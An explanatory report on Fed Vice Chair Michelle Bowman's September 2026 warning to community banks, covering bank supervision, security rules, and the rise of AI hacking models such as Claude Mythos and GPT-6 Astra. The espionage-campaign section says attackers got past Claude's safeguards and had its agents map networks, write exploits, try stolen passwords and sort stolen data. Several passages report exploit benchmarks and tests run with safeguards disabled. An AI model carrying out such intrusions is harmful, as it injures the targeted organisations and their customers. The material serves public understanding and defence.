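# Michelle Bowman's September 2026 warning to banks about AI cyber threats

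## Who supervises the cybersecurity of American banks

Michelle Bowman, the Vice Chair for Supervision of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), opened the Community Bank Cyber Workshop in Denver, Colorado, on 29 September 2026 with a pre-recorded video. The Federal Reserve holds the workshop every year for community banks, which are small, usually local, and commonly have less than $10 billion in assets. Bowman said that artificial intelligence (AI) is both a danger and a help to banks, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s Bowman Says AI Is Blessing and Threat to Bank Security* (2026).

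Three federal agencies supervise American banks, and a bank's charter, or licence to operate, largely determines which one examines it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks, which have federal charters, as well as federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. The Federal Reserve is the federal supervisor of state-chartered banks that join the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) is the federal supervisor of those that don't join, and it also runs the fund that repays depositors when an insured bank fails.

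State agencies also examine state-chartered banks, either jointly with the federal supervisor or by taking turns with it, according to *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell. At some small banks, the state agency does every other examination, and the Federal Reserve has told its examiners to rely on the state's work in those years as far as they can.

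The Federal Reserve also supervises holding companies, the companies that own banks. A small national bank may therefore deal with OCC examiners while the Federal Reserve supervises its parent. Bowman's staff examine only some of the country's community banks, so a banker who watched her video may well have answered to a different agency. She chairs the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, an interagency body that promotes consistency in examinations, but she does not run the OCC or the FDIC.

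### Michelle Bowman

The Vice Chair for Supervision is the Federal Reserve Board member who leads its oversight of banks and their holding companies. Bowman is the third person to hold the post. The Senate confirmed her 48 to 46 in June 2025, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Bowman confirmed as Fed vice chair for supervision* (2025). She succeeded Michael Barr, who had resigned from the post that February. Georgetown University's *Michelle Bowman* states that she took office on 9 June for a four-year term.

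Before that, she worked mostly in government and small banks. She was vice president of Farmers & Drovers Bank in Kansas from 2010 to 2017 and then the state's bank commissioner until November 2018, when she joined the Federal Reserve Board. The Federal Reserve's *Michelle W. Bowman, Vice Chair for Supervision* (2025) describes her as the only Board member with banking and state supervisory experience. *Bowman sworn in as Fed vice chair for supervision* (2025), a notice from the Independent Community Bankers of America, describes her as a fifth-generation community banker and the first person to fill the Board seat that Congress set aside for community banking. The trade group had lobbied for the seat.

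Bowman had already spoken about cybersecurity at small banks in June 2024, when she was still an ordinary member of the Board. In *Opening Remarks*, Bowman (2024) welcomed community bankers, regulators and law enforcement to a similar workshop that the Reserve Banks of Chicago, Kansas City and St. Louis had started the year before.

### The security terms, in one example

Suppose a bank with four branches lets customers download their monthly statements from its website. When a customer clicks on a statement, her browser sends the site a request containing her account number. The site checks that she has logged in but not that the account is hers, so she could get another customer's statement by changing one digit in the request.

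That missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its setup that an attacker could use. It can go unnoticed for years, and so far it has hurt nobody. An exploit is a working method of attacking the system through that flaw. Here it could be a short program that logs in as an ordinary customer, tries every possible account number and saves each statement that comes back. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability, in this case a few lines of code that check whether the account belongs to the customer who has logged in.

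A small bank often cannot patch a software flaw itself, because the code belongs to its core processor, an outside company that runs the bank's central account and payment software. Attackers can exploit the flaw until the core processor fixes the code and each bank that runs its own copy installs the new version.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. If someone gives such a model the website's code and asks it to look for flaws, it may identify the missing check and explain how to abuse it. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. An attacker could have an agent log in to the statement page, try a different account number, read the reply, write the exploit and run it. The bank's own technicians could give an agent nearly the same job and have it draft a patch at the end.

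Attackers and banks use the same skill to find flaws, and what matters is who finds them first and how fast the bank can act on what it learns. Bowman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, had already told a meeting of officials and private firms in May that AI tools were evolving rapidly, and much earlier than many people expected.

### From a speech to a rule

If federal supervisors want the four-branch bank to find and fix flaws like this one, they have several tools, the weakest of which is a speech. The bank would break no law by ignoring Bowman's call to deal with vulnerabilities, and no examiner could order a change based on the speech alone. The Denver talk was modest even for a speech, since the Federal Reserve notice that Newsroom America carried announced only "opening remarks". *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026), a report for the trade newspaper American Banker,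 summarizes her message as a call for boards and managers to be active in preventing cyber incidents and for supervisors to fit their oversight to a bank's size and complexity.

Still, bankers have a reason to listen, because Bowman's views reach the people who examine them. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), a memo from the heads of the Federal Reserve's supervision division, describes part of how this happens. The division's acting director passed on Bowman's priorities in August 2025, and by the end of October the division had issued a written statement of principles for its work.

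Guidance is a supervisor's published view of good practice, for instance that banks should test their websites regularly for missing checks. A bank may choose another method without breaking the law. Guidance can also steer examiners, as the Federal Reserve's statement of principles does. DWT's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) notes that officials can change guidance quickly because they do not need the formal process that a regulation requires. The Federal Reserve dated the first version of its statement 29 October 2025 and the second 21 April 2026. The third, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), followed on 24 September, five days before the Denver workshop.

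Supervisors put direct pressure on a bank through examinations, which are periodic reviews. An IT examination covers technology and security. Examiners can ask the four-branch bank when it last tested the statement page, which patches it has yet to install and what its core processor has promised. They also rate the bank, and a poor rating for management can limit what the holding company may do and slow down its applications.

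When examiners find a problem, they can issue a supervisory criticism, a formal finding that the bank must fix it. The usual form is a "matter requiring attention". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* sets out the order of escalation. For a shortcoming below the threshold for a criticism, examiners make a "supervisory observation", which is informal feedback. A matter requiring attention directs the bank to correct a deficiency, and a "matter requiring immediate attention" does the same for more significant, urgent problems. For serious enough deficiencies, supervisors can lower the bank's rating or begin an enforcement action. The criticisms go to the bank's managers and board in confidence, so customers would not normally learn that examiners had noticed the missing check.

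The level of the threshold matters for cybersecurity because a flaw that nobody has exploited has not yet caused the bank any loss. The agencies raised the threshold during 2026, and the version that the OCC and the FDIC adopted defines harm as financial harm to the bank. Crowell notes that a serious breach could still qualify if it led to lawsuits, compensation payments or large deposit withdrawals. To criticise the statement page before a breach, an examiner can argue that such losses could reasonably be expected, but this is harder than pointing out the flaw. If the bank has violated a banking or banking-related law or regulation, the examiner can issue a matter requiring attention without showing material harm. Crowell adds that examiners may cite violations of law for weaknesses they used to treat as poor risk management, although the agencies have said they intend to do so only for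 substantive violations, such as systemic ones.

Enforcement orders are legally binding on the bank. The main legal ground for them is an "unsafe or unsound practice", a phrase that Congress left undefined and that some courts have read as imprudent conduct with an abnormal risk of loss. The OCC and the FDIC list the consequences in the Federal Register (2026). An agency can order the bank to stop the practice, and if the danger is urgent it can issue a temporary order while the case is pending. It can also impose fines, which the statute's text sets at up to $25,000 a day for some reckless conduct. The FDIC can end the bank's deposit insurance, but this would put most banks out of business, so no supervisor would do it over a single faulty web page.

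An order is harsher on the bank that receives it, but a rule binds every bank it covers as well as the agency. Rules are also slow to make. The OCC and the FDIC proposed their new definition of an unsafe or unsound practice on 30 October 2025, reviewed 36 comments, and issued the final text on 27 August 2026, effective 2 November. Undoing it would typically take another round of notice and comment. The Federal Reserve adopted similar standards through guidance alone, and Crowell calls the resulting relief for holding companies the least durable part of the change.

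### What banks already had to do

Bowman made no new rule in Denver, but banks were not free to ignore their security before she spoke. Two duties already bound them.

The older one comes from the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 law under which the agencies set standards for protecting customer information. The Federal Reserve's standards are in its *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards*, and the other agencies have matching texts. Despite their name, the guidelines are mandatory, and the Federal Reserve treats them that way in its compliance guide for small institutions.

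A bank must have an information security programme, involve its board of directors in it and report to the board on it. It must also assess and control its risks, oversee its service providers, and adjust the programme as technology and threats change. At the four-branch bank, someone should have listed the statement page as a place where customer information could leak, decided how to test it, and asked the core processor what it does to find such flaws. The standards describe a process, leave most of the technical choices to the bank, and set no deadline for installing a patch. But a bank that changed nothing while attackers acquired much better tools would have trouble showing that it had adjusted its programme, so some of what a supervisor might urge in a speech about AI is arguably a legal duty already.

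The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers*, a rule from November 2021, requires a bank to tell its main federal supervisor about a serious incident within 36 hours. That period begins when the bank determines that such an incident has occurred, which may be long after the attacker got in.

Banks have to report fewer incidents than the phrase "serious incident" suggests. The OCC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021) explains that an incident must first cause actual harm to an information system or to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information in it. The missing check on the statement page is therefore not reportable while nobody has exploited it. The incident must also be significant enough to disrupt the bank's operations, cut customers off from their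 accounts or affect the stability of the financial sector, or be reasonably likely to do so. A bank would have to report a ransomware attack that kept customers from their money. If a thief copied a few hundred statements, this rule might not apply, although other duties to notify customers or officials could. An ordinary equipment failure can count, since the rule does not require an attacker.

When a service provider, such as a core processor, determines that an incident has materially disrupted its services to banks for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to, it must tell a contact at each affected bank as soon as possible. Each bank then has to decide whether its own 36 hours have begun. The rule applies to community banks as well as large ones.

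The supervisors also hold sensitive data about banks, but they have accepted a weaker obligation for themselves to report breaches. In July 2026, Pape reported in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (2026) that they had promised to tell banks within 72 hours about breaches at the agencies. The promise was made in a memo that banks cannot enforce.

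## How AI hacking became an urgent concern for banks, 2024 to April 2026

### Bowman's view in late 2024

In late 2024 Bowman, not yet Vice Chair, worried more that regulators would hinder banks' use of AI than that criminals would use it. On 22 November she told a Washington symposium on Japanese and American finance that officials "need not rush to regulate" the technology. She argued that if they were too cautious, banks would lose its benefits and the activity would move to firms outside bank supervision, where the risks would be harder to see.

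Most of the dangers she discussed come from banks' own use of AI. A model can produce false information, a bank can come to depend on outside suppliers, and an automated lending decision still has to comply with fair lending law. Bowman thought existing rules covered many of these risks. She wanted supervisors to look for gaps before adding rules, and to judge each use of AI by the harm it could do, with lighter oversight for low-risk uses. Her Denver message about fitting oversight to the bank follows similar reasoning.

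Bowman mentioned cyberattacks only briefly, mostly as a fear of AI sceptics. She spent longer on fraud and presented AI mainly as a remedy for it. The Treasury's financial crime unit had received more than 15,000 reports of check fraud between February and August 2023, involving over $688 million in actual and attempted transactions. The Treasury had also credited detection tools, some using machine learning, with preventing or recovering more than $4 billion in fiscal year 2024. Bowman did not discuss AI that could find a flaw in a bank's software and use it to break in.

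That omission was consistent with the evidence at the time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models of spring 2024 could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, and no model could complete an expert-level one before April 2025. Bowman said in the speech that people would almost certainly be surprised by how AI was eventually used. She remained optimistic, and in a speech on 27 April 2026 she predicted that AI would be a "force multiplier" for the financial system.

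### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its AI agent for programming. Over the next ten days it investigated, closed the attackers' accounts as it found them, and alerted victims and the authorities. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published on 13 November, attributed the operation with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state.

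The attackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. In its full report, Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions and listed major technology companies and government agencies among the victims, but no banks.

Human operators chose the targets and got past the model's safeguards. Copies of Claude did most of the technical work. They mapped each network, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, for example to approve the move from exploring a network to breaking into it, or to decide which data to take. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing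 its findings and giving approval.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, measured by effort, while people kept the most important decisions. But if an operator needs only ten minutes for every few hours of hacking, a small team can attack many organisations at once, which should worry banks that were previously too small to interest such a team.

Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check all of its findings. In November 2025 Anthropic still regarded such errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

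Outsiders could not verify much of this, because Anthropic held the records of what the attackers had asked Claude to do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Automate Cyber-Attacks With AI-Powered Claude Code* reported that Thomas Roccia, a senior threat researcher at Microsoft, complained that the company had given defenders almost nothing practical. He wanted the technical traces that security teams use to search their own systems for signs of the same attacker. Without them, a bank could not easily check whether it had suffered such an attack.

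### Which attacks on financial firms involved AI

Attacks on financial firms were already rising before Anthropic announced Mythos. The security vendor CrowdStrike (2026) announced on 14 May that "hands-on-keyboard" intrusions at financial institutions had increased by 43% worldwide and 48% in North America over two years. In these intrusions, a person types commands inside the victim's network rather than relying on an automated program.

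CrowdStrike attributes the 43% to attackers abusing trusted logins and online business software to get around older defences. It does not claim that AI was the cause. Criminals could abuse both logins and software without AI, and a count of live attackers is a poor measure of automation.

CrowdStrike does tie some other trends to AI, chiefly impersonation by groups linked to North Korea. One group doubled its operations by using AI-generated identities to infiltrate cryptocurrency exchanges, financial technology firms and consumer banks. Another tripled its pace by using fake recruiters and synthetic video meetings.

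The largest losses had a different cause. North Korean groups stole a reported $2.02 billion in digital assets in 2025, up 51% from the year before. Of that, $1.46 billion came from a single theft in which the attackers inserted malicious code into a supplier's software. CrowdStrike does not mention AI in its description of that theft. It also does not mention AI when it reports that the number of financial firms on websites where extortionists publish stolen data rose by 27% to 423, or that the group behind the most intrusions worked by deceiving people over the telephone.

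CrowdStrike sells AI security tools, so it has an interest in alarm about AI attacks. Its head of counter-adversary operations, Adam Meyers, said that AI was making every threat harder to stop and that defenders "have to meet AI with AI". The company announced the rise in intrusions as percentages, without the number of cases behind them. The figures are decent evidence that banks faced more attacks, but much weaker evidence of how many AI had made possible.

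### What Anthropic said Mythos could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual skill at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a month of testing inside the company. When a user told it to, the model could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are previously unknown flaws, in every major operating system and web browser.

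The testers put the model on an isolated computer with a program and its source code, and asked it to find a security flaw. It read the code for possible flaws, ran the program to test them, and wrote a report if it found one. A second copy of the model then checked whether the reported flaw was real and important.

The oldest flaw the model found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash machines over a network. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, although Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that years of automated testing and human review had missed.

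Mythos differed most from earlier models in its ability to exploit the flaws it found. A month before, Anthropic had written that Claude Opus 4.6, its previous leading model, was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Testers had asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws it had found in the part of Firefox that runs the code on web pages, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way on 29 more.

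Another test covered roughly a thousand open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The testers scored each result from 1, for a basic crash, to 5, for complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

An attacker might not need much skill to get such results. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model one evening to find a way to take over a computer remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning. The company says it did not specifically train Mythos to hack. The ability came with general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at writing patches. Other companies were pursuing the same improvements, so there was little reason to expect Anthropic to be the only one with such a model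 for long.

Readers could check only a small part of this in April. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and published digital fingerprints of some of its documents so that it could later prove what it had found. It also hired security professionals to review 198 of the model's reports. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. In one case, the model found a flaw in software that keeps a cloud computing service's customers separate from one another, but could not turn it into a working exploit.

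None of Anthropic's published examples involved a bank's own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The closest was a browser attack in which a hostile website could read data from another site the victim was using, such as a bank's. But banks use the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else, so flaws in that software make them vulnerable too.

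### Why Anthropic restricted access

Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, rather than selling the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists JPMorganChase among the launch partners. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model could make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

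Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers will use them to remove flaws before releasing code. As a precedent they cite "fuzzers", tools that feed a program huge amounts of random input to see if it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as some people had feared, but they also became a standard tool for making software safer. In the short term, however, attackers could gain the most if companies released powerful models carelessly. A restricted release gives defenders time to fix the most important software first.

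The company's main concern was exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos could turn a flaw into a usable tool and combine several such tools into a complete attack. The paper predicted on 22 May 2026 that models at this level would be widely available in six to twelve months, which would give banks until sometime between late November 2026 and May 2027 to prepare.

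### Independent tests of Mythos

The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview soon after the announcement. It began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges.

A real attack requires many such steps in a row, so the institute had also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site.

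These networks were easier targets than a well-run bank's because they had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had a way in, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It recommended regular security updates, access controls, secure configuration and thorough logging. In September, Bowman likewise called for basic security.

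The institute's April figures were soon out of date. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that in May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The institute estimated that models' performance on cyber tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of every eight months the previous November.

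Academic researchers meanwhile built harder tests of exploit writing. One, ExploitBench, uses 41 already patched flaws in the engine that runs web page code in Chrome and Edge. A model receives the unpatched engine and the patch, and has to write an exploit. An attacker can do much the same when a software maker publishes a fix, by studying the change to find the flaw and then attacking anyone who has not installed the fix. According to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview took full control of the engine with 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with any of the flaws under the same conditions, though one succeeded with two when it had special supporting software.

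On a second, broader test, ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 flaws within a two-hour limit, and Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15. The researchers had switched off some standard protections, which made the task easier than a real attack. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself in both tests, and ExploitBench's creators checked the company's results.

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates writing exploits from finding flaws and supports Anthropic on exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had judged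 the two models equal based on results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic's partners received.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the increase may be due as much to the amount of searching as to the models' skill. The best evidence for the sceptics comes from curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

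For a bank, Mythos's gain in writing exploits matters more than its gain in finding flaws. If older models could already find many of the same flaws, attackers did not need Mythos for that. The skilled work of turning a flaw into an attack had held them back, and Mythos could do much of it. Epoch AI concludes that wide access to such models would force organisations to install patches much faster or suffer more successful attacks.

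### The models that followed

Newer models soon surpassed Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Mythos 5, a modest improvement, in June. In September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first model to do so, according to Kovacs (2026) in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*. OpenAI applies that rating to models that can independently find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities across many well-defended systems. In April, the UK institute could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack such systems.

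The security testing company Irregular tested the same model, GPT-6 Astra, on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of complete attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59%, up from 27% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, Epoch AI had listed scores of 29% for Mythos Preview and 37% for Mythos 5. On Irregular's separate test of finding new flaws in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges but none in the top category.

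On 1 December the UK institute published results from Zero Energy, a much harder simulated network. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

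The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public could not expect the same help from the released versions. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, in eight months the best models had gone from succeeding in three of ten attempts on a weakly defended network to succeeding in all twelve on a better-defended one.

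Attacks at first grew more slowly than AI capabilities. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer of 2026, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Bowman's video played in Denver a week later.

### The meeting at the Treasury

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, gathered the heads of some of the largest US banks at the Treasury in Washington on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, without waiting for independent tests of the model. Anthropic said it had discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials before the release, so Bessent and Powell may have known more than the public did.

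Bloomberg's sources named five of the chief executives the officials had summoned: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, the only bank among Project Glasswing's launch partners, could not attend.

Bessent and Powell called the meeting at short notice, and reporters described it as urgent. Most of the executives were already in Washington for a board meeting of the Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for the biggest lenders, according to OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic’s Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks*, which summarises a CNBC report.

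One official has confirmed on the record that Bessent and Powell called the meeting. Kevin Hassett, the White House's national economic adviser, told Fox News that they "went through the cyber risks" to make sure the bankers knew about them, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

The rest comes from anonymous sources. Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026) relies on two. CNBC's confirmation, relayed in MPA's *Powell, Bessent convene banks over AI concerns*, came from people who were not authorised to speak. Several news organisations agree, but some may have talked to the same people. The Treasury did not immediately answer Bloomberg's questions, and the Federal Reserve and the banks declined to comment.

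Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the officials wanted to be sure that banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. The sources did not describe any order, deadline or new requirement. Some also said that the presence of Powell, the head of the central bank, made clear that the concern was about the financial system. The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk, and a warning from the Treasury alone might have looked like part of that dispute. Powell has not confirmed the sources' interpretation in any of these accounts.

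Hassett also told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials "have figured everything out". Carlini and colleagues present the restriction as the company's own decision and do not mention an agreement. Both accounts can be true, since the company had talked to officials beforehand, but how much say the government had is unclear.

Central banks in other countries also acted that week. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on Friday 10 April to discuss Mythos, and the Bank of England was planning a meeting with bank and insurance executives. In Washington, Bessent and Powell had invited only banks that regulators class as systemically important, meaning the failure of one could endanger the wider financial system. Community banks were not invited, although they use the same browsers and operating systems in which Mythos had found flaws.

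## How US supervisors changed their approach, April to September 2026

### Bowman's speech of 27 April

Bowman gave her own account of Mythos on 27 April 2026, twenty days after Bessent and Powell met the heads of the largest banks. She spoke at a cybersecurity roundtable run by the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators that looks for threats to the whole financial system. The Federal Reserve published her remarks on 1 May, after that week's meeting on interest rates.

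Bowman thought Mythos could help both banks and attackers. It speeds up the search for flaws, so a bank can find and fix its weaknesses sooner, but a malicious user could also find and exploit them. She expected similar models within weeks or months, and did not predict whether banks or attackers would gain more.

Most of the speech was about AI that banks use themselves. Bowman wanted supervisors to ask whether a bank relies on a tool for important tasks, how many employees can use it, and whether it affects customers directly, for example through lending decisions. She said small banks may lack the resources of larger ones but still need new technology, and that supervisory guidance should not get in their way.

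She also applied to AI a principle that the Federal Reserve had been introducing over the previous year, that supervisors should concentrate on "material financial risk". She said they were prioritising "those matters that lead to a bank's failure". This principle is hard to apply to software flaws because the same unpatched program could let an attacker destroy a bank's account records, which might ruin it, or copy a few hundred customer statements, which would not. An examiner who finds the flaw cannot know which attack will come.

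Bowman made three commitments about Mythos and similar models. Regulators would follow new developments and coordinate across government, as they had at the Treasury meeting, which she called "extremely beneficial". They would talk to banks regularly about the risks. They would keep reviewing their own approach, with advice from banks, suppliers and other experts. Banks of all sizes had told regulators they were concerned about access to Mythos. Bowman acknowledged this but did not promise them access.

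These commitments apply only to the regulators, and none has a deadline. The speech also gave banks no timeline for installing patches.

Bowman also announced something that may matter more to community banks, which is that the Federal Reserve was rewriting its third-party risk guidance on how banks should oversee outside suppliers. She called the existing guidance vague and said it should not stop banks from trying new tools. Simpler guidance could help a small bank buy AI security software. But the guidance also covers the core processor that holds the bank's code, so loosening it could reduce the pressure on that company to fix its flaws.

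### The new guidance on model risk

On 17 April, ten days before the speech, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC had issued new guidance on "model risk". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2, replaces guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement about systems that detect money laundering.

In this guidance, a "model" is a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. A formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to default is a model, but a spreadsheet that adds up loans is not, nor is software that only follows fixed rules. Model risk is the possibility that a bank will suffer financial harm because it relied on a model's results. The model may be wrong, or the bank may use an accurate model for something it was not built to do.

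A large bank might have a statistical model that scores how likely each card payment is to be fraudulent. Under the guidance, good practice begins with a clear statement of what the model is for. The developers then test it, for example on payments they did not use to build it. Before the bank starts using the scores, somebody validates the model by checking that its assumptions make sense and comparing its scores with actual frauds. The bank repeats these comparisons later, because criminals change their methods and the model may miss new kinds of fraud.

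The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism of a model by experts who are independent of its developers and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The bank should keep enough information about its models to understand the risk from each one and from all of them together. For instance, two models that depend on the same faulty data may fail at once.

The amount of checking a model needs depends on its inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk rises with the model's complexity and the number of assumptions behind it. Materiality depends on how much of the bank's business relies on the model and what the bank uses it for. A bank needs to do little more than list and monitor an unimportant model, but it should examine one that supports a major business line much more thoroughly. These principles still apply when the bank buys a model from a supplier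 that keeps the code secret.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, three times the usual ceiling for a community bank. A smaller bank can normally rely on its own risk management, unless it has many complex models or does business that is unusual for a community bank. The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

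### Why the agencies left out generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and simpler kinds of AI. In a footnote, the agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text, code or images, and agentic AI, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving". Bowman gave a fuller explanation ten days later. She said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose over the years, and that technology that changes this fast may need a different approach.

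Another reason to treat AI agents differently is that their work is harder to check. A bank can compare a fraud score with what happened, but an agent that reads code, runs commands and drafts a patch takes a long series of actions, many of which have no single right answer. In a risk report that spring, the OCC listed validation among the problems of advanced AI and said that the industry's methods were still developing, according to a summary by the law firm Goodwin, *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The OCC also listed cyber threats, data privacy, results that are hard to explain, and "data poisoning", in which someone corrupts the data that a model learns from. In the same report, it said banks might consider making wider use of generative and agentic AI for material financial decisions.

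Because of the exclusion, the guidance would not cover an AI agent that looks for flaws and changes code at a large bank. It would probably cover a statistical model that scores the bank's network traffic for signs of an intruder, although the agent could do more damage if it made a mistake. The guidance is about models that banks use, so it affects the threat from attackers with a model like Mythos only indirectly, by making it easier or harder for banks to adopt AI for defence.

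The agencies wrote that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the appropriate controls for the excluded systems. The bank must still obey existing law, including the security standards for customer information, whatever software it uses. SR 26-2 does not cover how to test an AI agent before letting it work on customer accounts.

The ABA Banking Journal (2026), published by the American Bankers Association, quoted a statement welcoming the exclusion and saying it would help banks, particularly community banks, to "pursue responsible innovation". *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in the newspaper American Banker, criticizes regulators for leaving bankers to work out the risks of agentic AI themselves. It cites a finding by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative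 AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. This figure is weak evidence of danger to banks, because very few people used generative AI in 2021 and almost any later number of lawsuits would be a huge percentage increase.

The complaint is reasonable, though, at least for large banks. Most community banks were below the $30 billion line, so they would have had to make their own decisions about AI agents even if the agencies had included agents.

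### What the agencies promised next

In *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), its version of the April guidance, the OCC announced that the three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future", asking the public about model risk in general and about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Goodwin took this as a sign that formal guidance would come. But a request for information is only a set of questions and creates no duties for banks. The agencies must read the answers before writing any guidance based on them, which could take many months. In early July, the press was still describing the request as a plan.

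Meanwhile, the OCC withdrew several of its own older documents on models, including guidance on credit scoring from 1997 and a booklet for examiners.

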